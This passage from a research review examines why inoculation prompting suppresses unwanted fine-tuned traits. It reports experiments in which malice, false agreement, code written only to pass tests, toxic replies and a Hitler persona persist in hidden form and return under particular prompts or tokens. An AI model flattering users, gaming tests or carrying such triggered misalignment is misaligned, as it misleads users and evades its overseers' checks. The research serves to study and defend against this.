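Another explanation is that the model learns the trait but ties it to the training prompt, so the trait seems to disappear when the prompt is removed. The simplest version of this explanation fails because it implies that any consistent prompt would have this effect, but in experiments by Grant and colleagues, models trained with random sentences or neutral instructions kept 95–97% of the trait. With prompts that asked for flattery instead of malice, final scores ranged from 12 to 84.

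A weaker version has better support. Most of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt, the general instruction at the start of a conversation. Inoculation was also weaker when they drew from several prompts instead of repeating one. For false agreement, the average score was 5.6 with one prompt and 41.1 with three, compared with 94.1 without a defence. If inoculation worked only by making the trait less surprising, varying equally strong prompts should make little difference. A trait is easier to tie to a fixed prompt, though the experiments do not establish that this caused the difference.

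In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated trait can remain almost intact. Their fine-tuning data led models to identify as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, no model did so under normal conditions, but the rate was 90% when the researchers used that prompt again. A different inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers to other questions only from 11% to 6%.

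*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the trait when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. The result is consistent with the trait being tied to its context, but a prompt that made the trait likely before training might also do so afterwards.

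Both explanations may be partly right. The instruction could weaken the signal for a general change while the remaining signal strengthens the link between the instruction and the trait. No experiment so far has measured how much each contributes.

Inoculation also fails when the model does not respond to the instruction as intended. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to misbehave often did not make the model misbehave, possibly because it refused them. Asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the written instruction with a specially trained label. In two of three models, this reduced code written only to pass the tests, but the method failed against false agreement and toxic replies.

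*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which marked unsafe training examples with a new "quarantine" token, reports some of the few results on differences between seeds. Misalignment on familiar test questions was 0.21 by default, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.51 when it contained the token. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with ordinary synonyms often brought misalignment back too, but to a degree that varied widely between seeds. Chance may therefore affect which prompts bring back a trait, even if inductive bias largely determines whether the model learns it broadly.
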